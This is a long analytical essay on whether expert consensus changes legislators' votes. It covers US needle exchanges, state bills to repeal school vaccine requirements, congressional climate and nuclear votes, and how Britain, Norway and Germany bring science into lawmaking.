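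An HIV outbreak changed some legislators' minds about needle exchanges. Scott County, Indiana, had 181 new HIV infections among its 23,744 residents in 2015, after an epidemic of painkiller injection. Exchanges were illegal there, and Indiana then legalised them. *Two steps forward, one step back* reports that a Congress with Republican majorities in both chambers relaxed the federal ban that December. Harold Rogers, the Republican who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, represented eastern Kentucky, where injected opioids were a serious problem.

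Under the 2015 terms, federal money may pay for staff and rent but not for the needles. Des Jarlais regards this restriction as mostly symbolic, because needles are a small part of a programme's costs. But it let members of Congress support the programmes without voting to buy needles. Opponents objected to what the money seemed to endorse, which may also be why Lee's message about needle exchange barely changed officials' policy preferences.

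### Repealing school vaccine requirements

Legislators can also undo a law that experts have supported for generations. Massachusetts required schoolchildren to be vaccinated in 1855, and every state now has such a law. Between 2015 and 2021, California, New York, Maine and Connecticut tightened theirs by ending religious and personal exemptions. In September 2025, Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced that the state would work to end all its requirements, saying every one of them "drips with disdain and slavery".

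The Associated Press counted at least 350 anti-vaccine bills in state legislatures in 2025, according to KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*. Most of the largest proposals have failed.

| State and date | Proposal | How the vote went |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, March 2025 | Religious exemption | House rejected it, 42 to 56 |
| Iowa, February 2026 | End requirements for schools | House committee approved it, 14 to 9; no law by the end of July |
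| New Hampshire, February 2026 | End all requirements | House killed it, 192 to 155 |
| New Hampshire, 2026 | End the hepatitis B requirement | House approved it; Senate set it aside for study |
| Florida, March 2026 | Exemption for reasons of conscience | Senate approved it, 23 to 15; House never voted |
| Idaho, March 2026 | Repeal childhood requirements | House committee stopped it |
| Louisiana, 2026 | End the meningitis requirement | House committee rejected it, 4 to 8 |
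| Arizona, June 2026 | Ban requirements by schools, governments and businesses | House 31 to 24, Senate 17 to 12; governor vetoed it |

Bergan and colleagues, writing in Good Authority, warned that partisan pressure might be stronger on vaccines than on the issues in their experiment. That pressure has not united Republicans. They held 91 of the 100 seats in West Virginia's House, so they cast at least 47 of the 56 votes against the exemption. In New Hampshire, 34 Republicans joined the Democrats in voting down the bill, according to NHPR's *NH House votes down anti-vaccine bill* (2026). Republicans also cast six of the eight votes to keep Louisiana's meningitis vaccine requirement, according to WBRZ's *GOP lawmakers block bill to drop school mandate for meningitis vaccine*.

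The debates suggest why. West Virginia Legislature's *House Rejects Senate Vaccine Bill* (2025) summarises more than two hours of argument, in which opponents of the exemption cited the measles outbreak in Texas and relatives disabled by polio. Some supporters said they would vaccinate their own children but wanted other parents to choose, while others called current vaccines "untested and unverified". The first group of supporters accepted the experts' judgement of the vaccines but gave more weight to the harm of compulsion. Ladapo made the same argument in October 2026, when he defended a plan to drop four of Florida's vaccine requirements on the grounds of parents' rights rather than whether the vaccines work.

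Expert agreement is only one possible reason for the failures. In a poll by KFF and the Washington Post, 81 percent of parents supported the requirements, and 2026 was an election year. Florida's House speaker, Daniel Perez, said he worried about children in school without vaccines "that have been working for decades", but he had also been feuding with Governor Ron DeSantis, who wanted the change. Idaho's main business lobby and its hospital association opposed the repeal there, according to East Idaho News' *Idaho committee rejects bill to repeal childhood vaccine requirements* (2026). Existing law also has an advantage, because the committees, second chambers and vetoes that once held up tobacco bills now hold up repeals.

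Smaller changes have passed. In 2025 Idaho barred businesses, schools and governments from requiring vaccines, though its childhood vaccination laws remained in force and parents could already opt out. Texas let parents download the exemption form instead of requesting it by post, and New Hampshire took away its health commissioner's power to add to the list of required vaccines. For the year to July 2026, the Association of Immunization Managers' *2025/2026 State Legislative Sessions* (2026) counted 84 bills to loosen requirements or widen exemptions and 18 to tighten requirements or narrow exemptions. Two of the 102 became law, both minor and both in New Hampshire.

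Opponents of school vaccine requirements have also gone around legislatures. No Florida legislator filed a bill for full repeal in 2026, but the health department can drop the rules on hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Haemophilus influenzae type b without the legislature. A doctors' group challenged that plan in October, and WLRN's *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates* (2026) quotes the department saying the timing now depends on the courts. West Virginia's governor ordered a religious exemption in January 2025, but the legislature has not written it into law. Douglas (2026) reports in *Vaccine Cases Combined Before High Court* that the state's highest court combined two cases on the question in October 2026. In December the US Supreme Court refused a Maine father's request for a religious exemption for his son.

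Legislators can no longer assume that official experts and the medical profession agree. Many state laws rely on the federal Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices to say which vaccines people should have. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all its members in June 2025, and that December their replacements voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. In Louisiana, the sponsor of the meningitis bill cited the revised federal schedule, while a paediatrician who testified against the bill cited the American Academy of Pediatrics.

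Some states have responded by changing which experts their laws name. The immunization managers counted 36 bills that would loosen the tie to the federal committee. Most would add medical societies or state health officials as alternatives, and a few would use the federal list as it stood on an earlier date. Fourteen such measures became law, all in states with Democratic legislatures or in the District of Columbia.

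## Climate and energy votes in Congress

Supporters of climate bills have had to build a new majority each time, unlike legislators who defend school vaccine requirements that are already law. Over the course of these attempts, the evidence that people are warming the planet went from suggestive to overwhelming, but the votes grew more partisan.

### Thirty years of findings and votes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, reviews climate research every six or seven years. In 1990 it said clear detection of human influence on the climate was probably at least a decade away. In 1995 it reported a "discernible human influence". In 2001 it put the chance that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming at more than two in three. That chance rose to over 90 percent in 2007 and over 95 percent in 2013, and in 2021 the panel called human influence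 "unequivocal".

Counts of scientific papers also show broad agreement that humans are causing climate change. The historian Naomi Oreskes reported in 2004 that none of 928 abstracts on climate change rejected this view. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues sorted 11,944 abstracts and found that about two thirds took no position, while 97 percent of the rest agreed that humans were warming the planet. In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues found four sceptical papers in a random sample of 3,000. These studies measure agreement only about the cause of warming.

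Four measures show the main changes in how Congress has approached climate policy. In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate a climate treaty, Robert Byrd and the Nebraska Republican Chuck Hagel offered a non-binding resolution against any treaty that left developing countries without new limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits, as the acid rain programme did. Its targets were 17 percent below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83 percent by 2050, according to *Climate Change and Clean Energy*, a summary from the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidised clean energy and electric cars instead. In 2025 Congress ended many of those subsidies early.

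| Vote | Latest IPCC finding on human influence | Democrats, yes–no | Republicans, yes–no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrd-Hagel resolution, Senate, 1997 | Discernible | 41–0 | 54–0 |
| Waxman-Markey, House, 2009 | Over 90% likely to be the main cause | 211–44 | 8–168 |
| Inflation Reduction Act, Senate, 2022 | Unequivocal | 50–0 | 0–50 |
| Inflation Reduction Act, House, 2022 | Unequivocal | 220–0 | 0–207 |
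| Law cutting back the subsidies, Senate, 2025 | Unequivocal | 0–47 | 50–3 |
| Law cutting back the subsidies, House, 2025 | Unequivocal | 0–212 | 218–2 |

In the table, independents count as Democrats. The vice president broke the tie in both Senate votes of the 2020s. The 1997 split comes from the names in the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997), and the 2009 split comes from ProPublica's *House Vote 477*.

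Some of these votes are poor measures of opinion on climate. Supporters of climate policy such as John Kerry and Joe Biden voted for Byrd-Hagel as a negotiating position. The laws of 2022 and 2025 also covered health care and taxes, so a senator could oppose either one for reasons unrelated to energy. In 2021, 19 Republican senators and 13 House Republicans voted for an infrastructure law that put tens of billions of dollars into the power grid, electric-car charging and other clean-energy projects. A month after the Inflation Reduction Act passed in 2022, 21 Republican senators voted for the treaty amendment on hydrofluorocarbons. The parties are therefore less divided on climate than the last four rows suggest.

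### What members disputed in hearings

Fisher, Waggle and Leifeld (2013), in *Where Does Political Polarization Come From?*, examined what the two sides disagreed about. They read the formal testimony from 71 congressional hearings on climate change between 2005 and 2008 and recorded whether each speaker accepted or disputed a set of claims.

| Claim | Share of statements disputing it, 2005–2006 (Republican majority) | Share disputing it, 2007–2008 (Democratic majority) |
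|---|---|---|
| Climate change is real and people cause it | 23% | 11% |
| Greenhouse gases cause it | 19% | 4% |
| Congress should regulate carbon dioxide | 41% | 16% |
| Regulation would not hurt the economy | 64% | 42% |

Fisher and colleagues concluded that by 2007 Congress was divided over the policy instrument and its economic effects, and no longer over climate science. Senator Barack Obama, who was worried about the coal industry in Illinois, was one of the speakers who warned of economic harm.

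There is good evidence that economic harm was a source of division, but the evidence about policy instruments is thinner. In 2007 and 2008 only 16 percent of statements opposed regulating carbon dioxide, not far above the 11 percent that disputed that humans cause climate change. The researchers also coded statements about specific instruments, carbon taxes and emissions trading, but the article doesn't report those results. *Polarizing Climate Politics in America* (Fisher, Galli Robertson and colleagues, 2018), a later study of hearings and interviews from 2015 to 2017, did find high polarization over the choice of instrument and the federal government's role.

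The apparent agreement on science may also reflect who was speaking. Republican members made 99 of the statements in the first period and 19 in the second, after they lost the majority. The coding was crude too. Ralph Cicerone, then head of the National Academy of Sciences, counts as speaking on both sides of whether people cause climate change, probably because careful scientists mention uncertainties.

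In February 2007 National Journal, a Washington magazine, asked a few dozen members of Congress from each party whether the evidence proved beyond a reasonable doubt that people were warming the planet. Among Democrats 95 percent said yes, compared with 13 percent of Republicans, down from 23 percent the year before. The samples were small, but the gap was wide enough to suggest that the hearings were a poor guide to what members believed.

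In January 2015 senators voted directly on climate science, through amendments to a pipeline bill. They agreed by 98 to 1 that climate change "is real and is not a hoax". An amendment stating that human activity contributes to it got 59 votes, 15 of them from Republicans. Another, which said human activity contributes "significantly", got 50, five of them from Republicans. Both needed 60 votes. A month later James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who had called global warming a hoax, brought a snowball into the chamber. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, replied that his colleagues could believe every major American scientific society or "the Senator with the snowball". *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) quotes the exchange. Whitehouse's appeal to scientific consensus had no visible effect on how legislators voted.

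The 15 Republicans who accepted a human contribution to warming are more informative than Inhofe, because all of those still in the Senate in 2022 voted against the Inflation Reduction Act anyway. In the model of one vote, a message about the cause of warming can only raise p, so it would not move a senator who already accepts the cause but objects to C, the cost. Fisher and colleagues argue that disputes over the science hide the real disagreement, which is over economic and political consequences. If they are right, a better consensus message would remove an excuse for opposing climate policy without answering the objection to its consequences.

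In 2009 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that Waxman-Markey would cost the average household a net $175 in 2020. Republican leaders said it would cost more than $3,000. They got this figure by dividing all the permit revenue in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study among American households, as if none of it would be returned to them. John Reilly, who co-wrote the study, wrote to the House Republican leader to object, but Republicans kept using the figure. Shifting the message from climate science to economics would not have avoided the problem.

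### Why the parties moved apart

Regional costs explain much of the Democratic opposition in 2009. Swing State Project, a blog on congressional elections, noted that the 44 Democrats who voted no came almost entirely from conservative districts, apart from a few on the left who wanted a stronger bill. Physics Today reported that many feared opponents would call them tax raisers. Michael Cragg and colleagues found in *Carbon Geography* (2013) that members from conservative, poorer areas with high emissions per person were consistently less likely to support climate legislation. Because high-emission areas were also conservative, it is hard to tell how much of the effect was due to cost.

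Costs explain the 2025 votes less well. Companies had announced most of their new clean-energy factories in Republican districts, and in March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy tax credits. In July only two Republicans, Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick, voted against the bill that cut back the credits, according to EY's *House clears massive tax and spending cut bill for President's signature* (2025). At least 19 of the 21 signers therefore voted for it.

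Party pressure probably outweighed local interests. ThinkAdvisor's *Trump Wins Broad Economic Policy Shift as House Passes Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the president threatened primary challenges. According to Axios (2025), Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against taking up the bill, Trump threatened to back a challenger, and Tillis announced he would not run again. Tillis objected mainly to the Medicaid cuts, so his case shows what can happen to a senator who defects but is weak evidence about climate votes.

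Party sorting is a second process, in which conservatives end up in one party and liberals in the other. In 2009, four of the eight Republicans who voted for Waxman-Markey held districts that leaned Democratic. Republicans gained 63 House seats the next year, many of them in conservative districts held by Democrats like those who had voted against the bill. The Democrats' unanimity in 2022 was therefore partly a result of members being replaced as well as persuaded.

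Sorting does not explain why the Republican position hardened. In 2003 John McCain brought an emissions cap to the Senate floor, where it lost 43 to 55 with six Republicans in favour. He campaigned for a cap again as his party's presidential nominee in 2008. By 2011 conservative websites were calling it "political suicide" for Mitt Romney to say that humans contribute to climate change. The change between those two campaigns was that a Democratic president was now asking for a climate law; the IPCC had published no new assessment.

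Leifeld and Fisher (2025), in *Up and Down With… Polarisation?*, tracked the division between the parties from 2013 to 2017, using debates in Congress and newspapers from four swing states. According to a summary from American University (2025), domestic political events, such as elections and policy fights, did more to drive the parties apart than natural disasters or international climate talks. Their data begin too late to explain 2009, but the finding fits the years around it.

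The influence of fossil-fuel money is harder to assess, for the same reason as that of tobacco money. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2020) examined 28 years of contributions and found that oil and gas companies gave more to members after they had voted against environmental bills. They concluded that the companies mostly reward existing supporters rather than win new ones. Lobbying may matter more. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) used share prices to estimate which firms would gain or lose from the Waxman-Markey bill, and calculated that lobbying cut its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. That estimate depends on many assumptions, but it suggests that money can affect a bill without changing a recorded vote.

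Donors can also influence which candidates survive a primary. Americans for Prosperity, founded by the owners of Koch Industries, which has large oil interests, asked candidates to pledge to oppose any climate bill that raised net government revenue. Hundreds of officeholders signed. The pledge's wording arguably left room for a carbon tax that returned all its revenue to the public, which economists later proposed.

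### The price economists wanted

On 17 January 2019 the Wall Street Journal published a statement by economists calling a carbon tax "the most cost-effective lever" for cutting emissions at the necessary scale and speed. Its first signatories included 27 Nobel laureates, all four living former chairs of the Federal Reserve and 15 former chairs of the president's Council of Economic Advisers. More than 3,500 American economists eventually signed. They proposed a tax that would rise every year and replace less efficient regulations, with all the revenue returned to citizens in equal payments. They also proposed a matching charge on imports from countries without a similar policy.

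This was about as favourable a test of expert consensus on a remedy as politics offers, because the experts agreed on a specific design and many had worked for Republican presidents. The statement was still partly a political bargain. Economists can judge whether a tax cuts emissions cheaply, but whether Congress should give up regulations in exchange, or pay everyone the same amount, depends partly on values. The list of signatures also doesn't show how many economists declined to sign.

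The 2019 economists' statement supporting a carbon tax changed almost no votes in Congress. A House bill that year to tax carbon and return the money had one Republican among its dozens of sponsors, and the Democratic leaders who controlled the House never brought it to the floor. The House had voted 229 to 180 six months before the statement for a resolution calling a carbon tax "detrimental" to the economy, and it approved a similar resolution by 222 to 196 in March 2024.

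An example shows why members avoid the tax. Suppose Congress taxes carbon dioxide at $40 a ton and Americans emit about five billion tons a year. The tax raises $200 billion, enough to pay each of 330 million people about $600, or $1,800 for a family of three. A family of three that causes 30 tons of emissions pays $1,200 in tax and comes out $600 ahead. One in a coal-burning state that causes 60 tons pays $2,400 and loses $600. Both see petrol go up by about 36 cents a gallon, and neither may connect the yearly cheque with the increase. As with the limit on the solvent, the losers are more likely than the winners to change their votes. Even in Washington State, which is reliably Democratic, voters rejected carbon prices in 2016 and 2018.

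A wind developer or carmaker that receives a subsidy knows exactly what it would lose if Congress repealed it, but taxpayers can't tell how much of their tax bill pays for it. Economists like subsidies less because subsidies leave the price of dirty energy unchanged, although some think they are worth the cost when they make a new technology cheaper for everyone later.

Congress could have passed a carbon tax by simple majority through reconciliation, so procedure doesn't explain why it chose subsidies. The tax was blocked in 2021 because Democrats needed all 50 of their senators and Joe Manchin of West Virginia would not accept it. He did accept the subsidies, along with a fee on methane leaks from oil and gas operations, which was the only price on a greenhouse gas in the law. The subsidies won over the last Democrat but no Republicans, as the office of Congressman John Garamendi, a California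 Democrat, complained on the day the House voted.

The subsidies did not last either. In 2025, Republicans ended them early and used the savings, roughly half a trillion dollars over ten years, to offset part of their tax cuts. Repealing a carbon tax would instead have cost the government money. The credits that survived longest included those for nuclear power and carbon capture, which Republicans had favoured before 2022. The 2025 law also delayed the methane fee until 2034.

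### A nuclear law with two opponents

In the summer of 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to pass the ADVANCE Act, which is meant to speed up the licensing of new reactors. The House had passed it 393 to 13 the month before, and its Senate sponsors and co-sponsors included Whitehouse and the Republicans Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and John Barrasso of Wyoming, according to World Nuclear News' *US Senate passes legislation to speed nuclear deployment*. The act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make its reviews "efficient, timely, and predictable", in the words of the NRC's *About the ADVANCE Act*.

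Experts had agreed that nuclear plants emit very little carbon, but not that licensing was what held the industry back. In *Congress wants to turn the nuclear regulator into the US industry’s cheerleader* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, disputes that licensing was the obstacle. The most recent American reactors support his doubts. The commission licensed two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and they opened about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost, mainly because of problems during construction.

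Experts had also not agreed that the ADVANCE Act was safe. The law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. Lyman (2024), in *"ADVANCE Act" Actually a Retreat on Nuclear Power Safety*, objected that Congress was erasing 50 years of independent oversight. He directs nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry. The law's supporters can reply that it keeps the commission's safety duties, and that slow reviews also cause harm when the alternative is a gas plant.

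The two senators who voted against the ADVANCE Act were Bernie Sanders and Edward Markey, co-author of the 2009 climate bill. Markey cited safety, nuclear weapons and waste as his reasons (Office of Senator Edward Markey, *Senator Markey floor remarks on ADVANCE Act*, 2024). Both senators were among the members most worried about climate change, so the vote did not divide senators by how seriously they took climate science.

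The Senate margin on the ADVANCE Act exaggerates the support for it, because leaders attached the text to a popular bill on grants for fire departments. The American Nuclear Society's *Senate passes nuclear ADVANCE Act; bill heads to Biden* calls that bill "a nearly bulletproof vehicle". Jeff Merkley of Oregon opposed the nuclear provisions in committee but voted yes for the fire grants, the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* reported. Most of the support was real, though, since a related nuclear bill had passed the House on its own that February by 365 to 36.

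Members of Congress did not have to agree about climate change to vote for the nuclear energy bill. *Carper, Capito, Whitehouse Applaud Senate Passage of Nuclear Energy Bill* (Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, 2024) presents the law as a victory for both the climate and energy security. A senator who completely rejected human-caused warming could vote yes for energy security alone. The law also cost voters nothing they would notice, and neither party's leaders opposed it. The carbon tax had much stronger expert agreement behind it but never came close to passing.

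### If doubt had been the obstacle

Support for climate action in Congress did not grow in both parties as the scientific evidence strengthened. This suggests that Congress's failure to act was not mainly due to members or their voters thinking scientists were divided, although many advocates have argued that it was.

| Decade | What votes should have looked like | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Members who accepted the science and members who doubted it vote on opposite sides | All 95 senators present backed Byrd-Hagel, including leading supporters of climate action |
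| 2000s | Doubters in both parties start to come over | A cap failed in the Senate with 6 Republicans for it (2003) and passed the House with 8 (2009), then died without a Senate vote |
| 2010s | Majorities in both parties pass a main remedy | 98 senators agreed that climate change is real; neither chamber passed a carbon price |
| 2020s | Near-unanimous votes | A subsidy law passed without any Republicans, and Republicans reversed much of it three years later |

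The Republican record contradicts the claim in every decade after the first. The claim could still hold if perceived consensus is what matters and Republican members went on believing that scientists disagreed. The National Journal poll partly supports this explanation. But the share of Republicans who accepted that humans were causing climate change fell in the same months that the IPCC was raising its confidence, so the state of the research alone cannot explain their doubt. It seems more likely that members took their view of the science from their party's position on the policy.

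The Democratic record fits the claim better. Democrats went from unanimous support for Byrd-Hagel to 83 percent support for a cap in 2009 and full support for the subsidies of 2022. Scientific agreement could have contributed to that change by giving party leaders and activists a reason to make climate a priority. But both parties had access to the same agreement, and roll calls alone can't show why only one of them acted on it.

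## How other countries bring science into legislation

On 28 October 2008, Britain's main parties joined in passing the Climate Change Act through the House of Commons by 463 votes to 3 (House of Commons, *Commons Journal 264*, 2008). The Act set a legal limit on greenhouse gas emissions. Eight months later, Democrats and Republicans in the US House of Representatives split over the Waxman-Markey climate bill, although legislators in both countries had the same IPCC reports. Britain may have had a better way of getting research into law, or its parties may just have happened to agree. Norway and Germany use other methods, which gives some basis for comparison.

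### Britain: briefings, committees and a legal duty

British ministers write nearly all the bills that become law, and their party usually has a majority in the Commons. An expert finding therefore has the most influence if it reaches a minister before drafting starts. Parliament's own sources of expertise mostly serve members who will vote with their party regardless of what they read.

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is a much smaller counterpart to the American Office of Technology Assessment. Its staff write briefings of about four pages, outside specialists check the drafts, and a board of MPs, peers and scientists oversees the work. The briefings make no recommendations, and ministers can ignore them without consequence.

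A select committee of MPs from several parties also scrutinises each government department, questioning witnesses and publishing reports. The committees rarely amend bills, but ministers normally reply to their recommendations within about two months. In *Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton traced the recommendations of seven committees and found that governments accepted about 40 percent, though ministers probably intended to act on some of these anyway. The political scientist Marc Geddes, who observed committees at work, describes members relying heavily on what witnesses tell them in person and treating research as one kind of evidence among several.

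The UK's Climate Change Act gives experts a formal role in setting limits on emissions. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) explains that the act set a legally binding target for 2050 and requires governments to set five-year limits on emissions, called carbon budgets, 12 years in advance. An independent Climate Change Committee advises on the level of each budget and reports every year on progress. Ministers must take the advice into account and respond to the reports, but they decide the level, and both chambers vote on it.

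The Climate Change Committee cannot enforce anything, but campaigners can take ministers to court over their legal duty under the Climate Change Act. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plan for meeting its carbon budgets was unlawful. Ministers whose plan is inadequate have to write another, whereas an American committee that ignores a Congressional Budget Office estimate may need 60 votes to get its bill through the Senate.

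### Norway: commissions that draft the bill

Norwegian governments often appoint a temporary commission before they legislate. A ministry writes the commission's instructions, picks its members and usually supplies its secretariat. The members include academics, civil servants and representatives of interest groups such as unions and employers. They often work for a year or more, and many commissions deliver a complete draft law with commentary. The ministry then invites public comments and writes its own bill for the Storting, the parliament.

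Experts therefore take part before any text is written, and interest groups have to argue with them before anybody has taken a public position. A legislator who later reads the bill can see which members dissented and why. In the solvent example, the toxicologists, the manufacturer and the water company would have negotiated the limit together.

Johan Christensen and Cathrine Holst, whose data on these commissions go back to the 1970s, found that academics hold a growing share of the seats and that the reports cite more research than they used to. This is good evidence that academics have more access, but weaker evidence that they have more influence, because a ministry can appoint professors who already favour its plan.

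Norway's commission on drug reform shows that an expert proposal can reach parliament as a bill and still fail there. Erna Solberg's government instructed the commission to work out how to move responsibility for drug use from the courts to the health service, so the government had made the main decision before the experts began. The commission reported in December 2019 with a draft law that would have ended punishment for possessing small amounts of drugs. The government put a version of it to the Storting in 2021, but the central proposal failed after Labour, which had earlier supported the general direction, came out against it.

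Interest groups can also stop a recommendation before it becomes a bill. In 2015 a Norwegian commission on green taxes, dominated by economists, proposed extending the carbon price to farming. Four years later the government settled for a voluntary agreement with farmers' organisations. Farmers avoided the tax even though Norway already taxed carbon in much of its economy and its economists had a commission with no American equivalent.

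### Germany: members and experts at one table

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, can set up an Enquete commission to study a broad question, and must do so if a quarter of its members ask for one. Members of parliament and outside experts serve on it and have equal votes. The parties choose the experts, so each side has specialists it trusts. Fong's findings about allies on committees suggest that this could matter, since a member who works for two years with an expert her own party nominated has less reason to suspect bias.

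The best-known of these commissions worked on the atmosphere from 1987 to 1990, and its experts included the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen. Members from rival parties agreed that the climate threat was serious and recommended cutting carbon dioxide by 30 percent by 2005, but they could not agree on nuclear power, which already divided the parties. In 1990 the government adopted a target of 25 to 30 percent, which had no legal force and which Germany missed.

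The Bundestag also has a technology assessment office, which a research institute in Karlsruhe has run under contract since 1990. Members from each parliamentary group choose its topics, normally by consensus. This makes it hard for a new majority to see the office as belonging to the other side, as some Republicans saw the Office of Technology Assessment.

Germany passed a climate law in 2019 that set yearly emissions limits for each sector and created a council of experts to check the figures. Transport exceeded its limits, and in 2022 the council judged the transport ministry's plan for catching up inadequate. In 2024 the governing coalition changed the law so that compliance depends mainly on total emissions across all sectors. Senate Republicans did something similar when they chose a new baseline in 2025. In both cases the majority changed the rule that had given the experts' number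 its effect.

### Jasanoff on how nations judge experts

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, argues in *Designs on Nature* (2005) that these institutions reflect deeper habits she calls civic epistemologies, a society's settled ways of testing claims to knowledge before acting on them. Americans trust numbers and let rival experts challenge each other in court or before agencies. The British trust the judgement of people with a record of public service. Germans look to a body that represents every relevant viewpoint and expect it to reason its way to a common position.

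Her comparison of the three countries covers research on human embryos. In Britain, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed in 1984 that scientists be allowed to use embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament made that the law in 1990. Germany's Bundestag banned such research the same year. The US Congress has never passed a law that covers all embryo research, but since 1996 it has denied federal money to research that destroys embryos.

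All three legislatures had the same embryology available. They differed over what an embryo is owed, the kind of dispute Pielke compared with abortion. Germany's memory of Nazi medicine might explain its law without any theory of expertise. Jasanoff would reply that a country's way of deciding what counts as a fact cannot be separated so neatly from its values. That may be true, but it makes her account hard to test, because almost any difference in policy could count as a difference in civic epistemology.

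### What British MPs know about climate science

If the British route worked by informing legislators, MPs should know the main findings well. Kenny and Geese (2025) asked 100 MPs when global emissions had to peak to keep a realistic chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, offering years at five-year intervals from 2025 to 2050. The IPCC had put the date at 2025, and newspapers from the Guardian to the Daily Mail had reported it. Fewer than 15 percent of the MPs chose the right year, according to the Tyndall Centre's *MPs and public overestimate time left for climate action, study finds*, compared with the 17 percent expected from random guessing among the six options.

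Most MPs thought there was more time than the IPCC did, so the errors were not random. One question about a date is a narrow test, and an MP could forget the year but understand the problem well. Still, most of these legislators got the IPCC's headline date wrong, even though they had an expert committee working for them by statute.

Johnstone's *Confusion among MPs over net zero* reports a YouGov survey of 108 MPs from April 2025. In it, 66 percent recognised that stopping climate change requires net zero, the point at which emissions and removals balance, and 84 percent supported Britain's target of reaching it by 2050. At least 18 percent of those surveyed therefore supported the target without affirming the scientific reason for it.

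This looks like cue-taking. An MP who trusts her party or the Climate Change Committee does not need to know the reasons for the number. This works as long as the people she follows continue to agree.

### How the Act came about

The political agreement came before the committee. Two Friends of the Earth campaigners drafted a climate bill in 2005, and 412 MPs, nearly two thirds of the House, eventually backed their campaign, according to Carbon Brief. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, took it up in September 2006. He had hugged a husky on an Arctic trip to change his party's image, according to the Smith School's *Conservative's plan to scrap net zero target* (2025). The Labour government had said no bill was necessary, but David Miliband, the environment secretary, reportedly remarked that Labour could not be the only major party against one, and the government announced a bill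 that November.

Scientific and economic advice had helped make the case for legislation. The government's 2006 review by the economist Nicholas Stern had concluded that cutting emissions would cost far less than climate damage. But Labour acted when the Conservatives did, and competition between the two parties pushed policy in the direction the experts wanted.

Cameron called for an independent body of experts that could adjust the targets itself, but governments kept the final say. In January 2008, Conservative peers tried to rename the committee a "Commission" and lost by 81 to 171, according to UK Parliament's *Climate Change Bill [HL]* (2008).

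The committee most clearly influenced the bill before being formally set up. The bill originally aimed to cut emissions 60 percent from 1990 levels by 2050. The prime minister asked a shadow version of the committee for early advice, and it recommended a deeper cut. Griffiths (2008) welcomed that advice in a parliamentary motion, *Climate Change Bill (No. 2)*, two weeks before the last Commons votes. The government accepted 80 percent, and a package of amendments that included the new target passed by 476 votes to 5. The advice changed the bill's central target within weeks, at a time when both main parties wanted to look ambitious.

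MPs resisted the committee's advice on international aviation and shipping for much longer. Its chair, Adair Turner, said that the target should cover these emissions, but a Liberal Democrat clause on them lost by 62 to 280. CCCEP's *How influential is the UK’s Committee on Climate Change?* notes that Parliament again disregarded the committee's advice on shipping in 2016. In June 2026, 18 years after the original advice, a minister finally brought regulations to the Commons that formally count both sectors' emissions, as the debate published by Westminster Brief shows.

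The near-unanimous vote slightly overstates the consensus. At an earlier stage, in June 2008, the bill passed by 344 to 3, but Challen (2008) complained in *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill*, a motion critical of the Conservatives, that far fewer than a third of their MPs had voted for it. Many Conservative MPs were absent.

### The same committee without party agreement

The seventh carbon budget was due by the end of June 2026. The government adopted the Climate Change Committee's advice to cut emissions by 87 percent from 1990 levels, setting a limit of 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By then Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, had promised to repeal the Act. The table compares her party's votes with those of 2008. The Lords figures include the two tellers who count each side, but the Commons figures do not.

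| Vote | Result | Conservatives for and against the climate measure |
|---|---|---|
| Commons passes the Climate Change Act, October 2008 | 463 to 3 | 131 for, 3 against |
| Lords add words of regret to the seventh budget, 23 June 2026 | 61 to 60 | 1 for, 57 against |
| Commons approves the seventh budget, 24 June 2026 | 329 to 93 | 0 for, 85 against |

The 2026 figures come from UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) and TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The only Conservative in the Lords was Lord Deben, who co-sponsored the campaigners' bill in 2005, when he was known as John Gummer, and later chaired the committee.

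Between 2008 and 2026, science reached Parliament by the same route and grew stronger, but the Conservative vote reversed. This is better evidence than any comparison between countries, because the institution stayed the same. Badenoch said she still believed climate change is real. The objections in the Lords amendment were about energy prices, deindustrialisation and cuts to livestock, not findings about the climate. Members of Congress had shifted their argument from the causes of climate change to the costs of climate policy in much the same way.

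The pressure on the Conservatives had also changed. Cameron had been trying to win back moderate voters, while Badenoch faced Reform UK, a party to her right that led the polls in October 2025 and had promised to "ditch net-zero". Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who had raised the target to net zero in 2019, called the repeal plan a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded 'catastrophic mistake' by May*).

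No Conservative MP voted for the budget, but their views were less settled than the vote suggests. ECIU's *Poll shows confusion among MPs over net zero* reports that in April 2025, fourteen months before the vote, 39 percent of the Conservative MPs surveyed agreed that net zero by 2050 is impossible and 29 percent disagreed. The sample probably included only about twenty Conservatives, so the gap amounts to a couple of people.

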